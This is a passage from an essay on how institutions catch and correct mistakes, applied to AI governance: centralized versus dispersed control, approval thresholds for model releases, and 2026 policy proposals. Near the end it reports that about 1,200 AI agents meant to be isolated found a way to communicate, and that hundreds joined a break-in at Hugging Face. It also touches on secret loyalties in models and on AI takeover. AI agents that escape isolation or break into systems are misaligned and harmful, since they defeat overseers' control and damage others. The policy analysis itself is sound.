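In 2024 a study alarmed many cooks by suggesting that black plastic kitchen utensils could expose people to nearly the safe limit of a flame retardant. When calculating the limit, the researchers had multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, so the exposure was actually less than a tenth of the limit. After someone found the mistake, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked an OpenAI model to check the paper's arithmetic, and it found the mistake too. Software can now check the arithmetic in every paper at very little cost.

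Easier checking would have helped in several cases where institutions failed. Critics of the *Lancet* study on hydroxychloroquine compared its figures with public records of Australian deaths, which an AI system could have done before publication. Sub-postmasters might have used AI instead of an expert to search Horizon's error logs, but only if they had been able to get the logs.

Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI model that offered counter-evidence. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was useful here because the researchers had told it to argue for the truth, but a propagandist could use the same persuasive ability to spread falsehoods.

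However, AI mainly helps people notice mistakes, and somebody still has to decide to change course. Making criticism easier also leads to more false alarms. Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 sound studies and 100 seriously flawed ones, and flags 2% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones. It will raise 290 alarms, 200 of them false, and overworked officials may start to ignore them all.

If auditors, courts and legislators have AI as capable as that of the company or ministry they are examining, their checks could become more thorough than ever. If they have to use weaker versions, they may miss a hidden bias or secret loyalty in a model. Hadshar recommends sharing the most capable AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. She and Forethought both recommend auditing models for secret loyalties. Forethought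 also wants armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, so that one company's hidden instructions could not control every weapon.

### Where the comparison with the WHO fails

The WHO could not use force against Japan's officials or Italian journalists, or withhold their wages, so the officials could depart from its advice and the journalists could expose how it had withdrawn a report. A government that controlled an army of obedient machines could do both. The WHO's record is therefore weak evidence of how long a mistake would last if nobody could ignore the institution that made it.

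Today's AI companies resemble the WHO more closely as advisers, because many people and organisations put their questions to a few widely used models. If thirty small countries each asked the same model to draft a pandemic plan, all thirty plans could contain the same error, just as they might if the countries had copied the WHO. Governments could compare the draft with one from a rival company's model, but both might contain the same mistake. A company can correct a wrong answer for every future user with a single update, which is much faster than persuading committees and ministries one at a time. The update would not correct plans that governments had already printed, so the company would still have to tell them about the error.

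## One authority over AI or several

If many people can build dangerous AI systems, a mistake by any one of them could harm everybody. An authority strong enough to stop them all could prevent such mistakes, but its own mistakes would affect everybody. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025) argued that people who worry about AI have divided into two camps, depending on which of these dangers they fear more.

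Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described two camps. One fears anarchy. It worries that AI will let almost anyone improve a biological weapon, which in the past only a leading biologist could have done, and it wants central control over the most capable models. The other fears that a few officials or companies will control AI and use it to shape how everyone else gets information. It wants to spread control widely, for example by letting anyone download the models. Ngo leaned towards the second camp but thought both had a point. He associated central control with Democrats and dispersed control with Republicans.

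These labels are a poor guide to what people would do with power. Some readers objected that Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley leaders who praised decentralisation stood to gain from centralisation. Ngo replied that such people might favour decentralisation only until they could centralise power themselves, though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical. If he is even partly right, it is safer to judge a proposal by what it would let its backers do than by what they say they want.

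An authority could also control AI either by deciding which models companies may release or by owning and running the most capable models itself. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market but cannot use it against anybody. A single regulator of AI might wrongly block or permit a model, whereas a single owner could also use AI to get rid of its critics. The arguments for one regulator are therefore much stronger than those for one owner.

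### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The best argument for central control is that people can learn only from mistakes they survive. A company can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs the model on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. If a published model turned out to help people make a pandemic weapon, the company would learn of its mistake too late to correct it.

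Having many developers makes it more likely that one will release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose ten companies could each build the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If one equally fallible authority decided for all ten, the chance would be 10%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on whoever most underestimates the danger.

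Governments accepted this reasoning for smallpox. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker died after catching the disease at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory was studying the virus. Over the next few years, other countries destroyed their stocks or sent them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. The WHO persuaded them to do this, though it had no power to order it, and its teams still inspect both sites. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington. Controlling AI in this way would be harder because model weights are much easier to copy and hide.

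A central authority would also have to know which models are dangerous. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This is a good reason to be cautious about releases, but officials at a central authority would have to rely on the same methods and could be wrong for the same reasons as the companies.

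One reader of Ngo's talk argued that centralising AI development might be necessary for human survival, and that people who care about safety should be prepared to win the struggle for power. People who believed this would have little reason to give the power back afterwards, because they would think it risked everybody's lives. Ngo suggested that centralising control of AI might make it easier for AI to take over, so a central authority could itself make an irreversible mistake.

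### A mistaken rule that binds everyone

In the late 1950s companies in West Germany and Britain began selling thalidomide as a sedative. In the United States Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe, and it never went on general sale there. In 1961 doctors elsewhere found that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. With a single regulator for all these countries, American families would have escaped only if someone as stubborn as Kelsey had been in charge.

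The US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) note in *The Digital Gorilla* that critics have since complained repeatedly of a "drug lag", in which safety reviews keep useful medicines from patients. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell tested this complaint by comparing the US with Britain, which had different rules, and found that many new drugs had reached British patients first. He could not have made this comparison if both countries had used the same regulator.

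Mistaken bans are particularly hard to recognise, because people do not see the benefits they have missed. Ngo blamed environmental campaigners for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. He admitted to exaggerating a little, and a reader replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing the problem. People can use evidence to argue about this, because France built far more nuclear power relative to its size than most countries and can be compared with them. Ngo feared that campaigners for AI safety could do similar harm. A ban on openly available models, for instance, might hold back research into how models work, and if every country adopted it, nobody would know what that research would have found.

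Comparing countries helps only when the damage stays in one place and people have time to react. Refusing thalidomide protected a country from it, but banning a dangerous AI model would not protect a country from a pandemic that somebody elsewhere used the model to start. Leaving authority with several governments therefore suits decisions they can make separately and later reverse, such as whether schools may use chatbots. The case for central control is stronger when a single release could harm everybody and nobody could withdraw it.

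### How many approvals should a release need?

Sah and Stiglitz's comparison of hierarchies and polyarchies applies to releases of AI models. Each extra approval a developer must obtain blocks more dangerous models, but also more safe ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in 100 is dangerous and that each reviewer independently approves 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones.

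| Approvals required | Safe models released, out of 99 | Chance that the dangerous model gets through | Harm needed to justify adding this approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.1 | 10% | 5.5 times the benefit of a safe release |
| Two | 89.3 | 1% | 52 times |
| Three | 84.9 | 0.1% | 496 times |
| Four | 80.6 | 0.01% | 4,716 times |

Requiring a second approval blocks another 4.7 safe models and reduces the chance of a dangerous release by nine percentage points. It is worthwhile only if a dangerous release would do more than about 52 times (4.7/0.09) as much harm as a safe release does good. One approval may be enough for a model whose worst likely use is writing fraudulent emails, but three or four would be easy to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

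Each further approval is justified only if the harm is roughly ten times greater. Two people whose estimates of the worst case differ by a factor of ten should therefore disagree by only about one on how many approvals to require, if they accept the same figures for the reviewers. They might disagree more about how good the reviewers are. If the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes on dangerous models, the second approval stops fewer dangerous models but blocks just as many safe ones, so the harm needed to justify it rises from 52 times the benefit to about 118 times.

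Developers could also weaken the rule by resubmitting a dangerous model until somebody approves it. If each review has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving the model, it has a 41% chance of being approved within five attempts. A regulator could prevent this by refusing to review a model again unless the company has changed it or produced new evidence.

The number of approvals can depend on how reversible the release is. A regulator might require one approval for a model that stays on the company's computers, where staff can withdraw it, and three before anyone publishes its weights.

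### What leaders proposed in late 2026

Between September and the end of November 2026, political leaders put forward four plans for making AI safer. The most specific is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's name for AI), which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company training and deploying frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive their reports and make sure staff fix the problems.

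*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies committed only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

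*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors could find a mistake and complain to the board committee, but only the company could reverse it. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish what the auditors find.

Corporate financial audits once had a similar weakness. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required independent board committees to hire and oversee auditors, and created a separate body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes a board committee but no body to inspect the auditors.

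The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

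Burnham's plan would let more outsiders look for a developer's mistakes, but he has not said who could overrule the developer. The Prime Minister's Office also says that the AI Security Institute will offer to evaluate companies' models and share its expertise with other countries. A small country that took both its standards and its test results from the institute would have no independent check on either, like a health ministry that copied the WHO's pandemic plan. But Burnham asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him, so outside experts can dispute its reasoning.

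António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on 23 November for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Nobody yet knows who could challenge the overseers. If governments wrote the framework into a treaty, it might also be slow to correct. The amended International Health Regulations took effect more than 15 months after governments adopted them.

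The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster way to change its rules. Governments can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member about six months later without new ratification. They first agreed to halve production of the most damaging chemicals. In 1990, after scientists found that the damage was worse than expected, they agreed that rich countries would end production by 2000. Negotiators could design an AI treaty in a similar way, with general duties in the main text and technical limits in a part that governments can change by vote.

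The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security commits its signatories to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help other developers avoid repeating a mistake, but a signatory can presumably skip outside testing if it considers it inappropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

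All four plans mainly address mistakes by developers and would do much less to correct mistakes in the shared standards. The companies in the White House accord will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If those standards omitted some danger, every company could pass its audit and still have the same gap, just as health agencies on several continents shared a gap when they all taught their staff the droplet theory.

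### Checks on a central authority

Ngo thought that an agency with a veto over AI releases would not be enough, and compared the task to writing the US Constitution, which was meant to prevent both anarchy and concentrated power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also want a system modelled on federal government, with several overlapping authorities instead of one. People, states, companies and AI systems would check one another. The three researchers acknowledge that this presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy. A worldwide agreement would have to include China, where courts and newspapers cannot freely challenge the government, so foreign inspectors would have to do more of the checking there.

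Petter Törnberg (2026) makes more specific suggestions in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. He proposes rules for groups of AI agents that work together, such as agents that write and review scientific papers, rather than for regulators of AI. But he draws on research into human institutions, so several of his principles also suit a body that governs AI.

One principle is to separate tasks that need different kinds of judgement and let people appeal to someone independent. The WHO did neither when aerosol scientists challenged its position on airborne transmission, because the experts responsible for the guidance also judged the challenge. An AI authority could have one body write the rules, another inspect companies, and a court or tribunal hear appeals. Törnberg warns that appeals may repeat the original bias unless the people who hear them are genuinely independent.

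Dividing authority between separate bodies can cause years of delay. Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster the government replaced it with an independent regulator, and no reactor restarted under the new rules until August 2015, partly because the reviews took so long. In the meantime Japan burned more imported fuel. An AI regulator could limit the danger of such delays by keeping a block on a model in force during the appeal, but the developer of a safe model would still have to wait.

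Publishing dissent is much quicker. The WHO received the aerosol scientists' petition on 1 April 2020, and most governments learned of it only when the open letter appeared 96 days later. If the WHO had published the petition with its reply, ministers could have compared the arguments in April. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and this did not stop the committee from cutting rates at two special meetings in March 2020. However, a company could use one expert's published doubts as an excuse to ignore a sound ruling. Reviewers may also imitate each other, so Törnberg suggests recording each one's assessment before they see the others'.

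Rival evaluators would have helped the WHO only if they had used different methods, as Japan's contact tracers did. Törnberg recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Human evaluators could likewise use different tests. Running the tests at the same time would save months, but each additional evaluator with access to a dangerous model would add to the risk of a leak.

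Companies should not choose among the rivals, because they would tend to pick the most lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings retaken. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Governments could use the same method for the auditors in the White House accord, with the companies paying into the fund.

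Expiry dates force officials to look at a decision again. Under the IHR, the Director-General's temporary recommendations already expire after three months unless renewed, but the WHO's advice on masks had no such limit. If the advice of 29 January 2020 had expired every 30 days, staff would have had to reconsider it on 28 April, the first expiry date after the WHO reported that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. That was 38 days before the WHO changed its advice. But staff might have renewed the advice, just as British officials repeated the droplet theory in version after version of their evidence review.

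A good rule can also expire because nobody renews it. In July 2023 the US Congress failed to renew the law under which federal inspectors checked security at high-risk chemical plants, and the inspections stopped. For AI, expiry dates are safer for an authority's emergency powers than for limits on dangerous releases. Those limits could instead have a fixed review date and stay in force past it, with officials publishing their reasons for keeping them.

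None of these checks would be fast enough during an emergency, when somebody has to be able to stop an AI system before an appeal body has met. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Törnberg, about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

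A government could let one official halt any model for 30 days, and require an independent panel's agreement to extend the halt. A mistaken halt would then last at most 30 days, unless the panel made the same mistake. When the WHO's emergency committee split evenly in January 2020, Tedros held back from declaring an emergency. When the danger is irreversible, an evenly split panel should instead extend the halt. The official might also abuse the power, for instance by halting the models of a company that had criticised the government, so the official must not be able to appoint or dismiss the panel's members.
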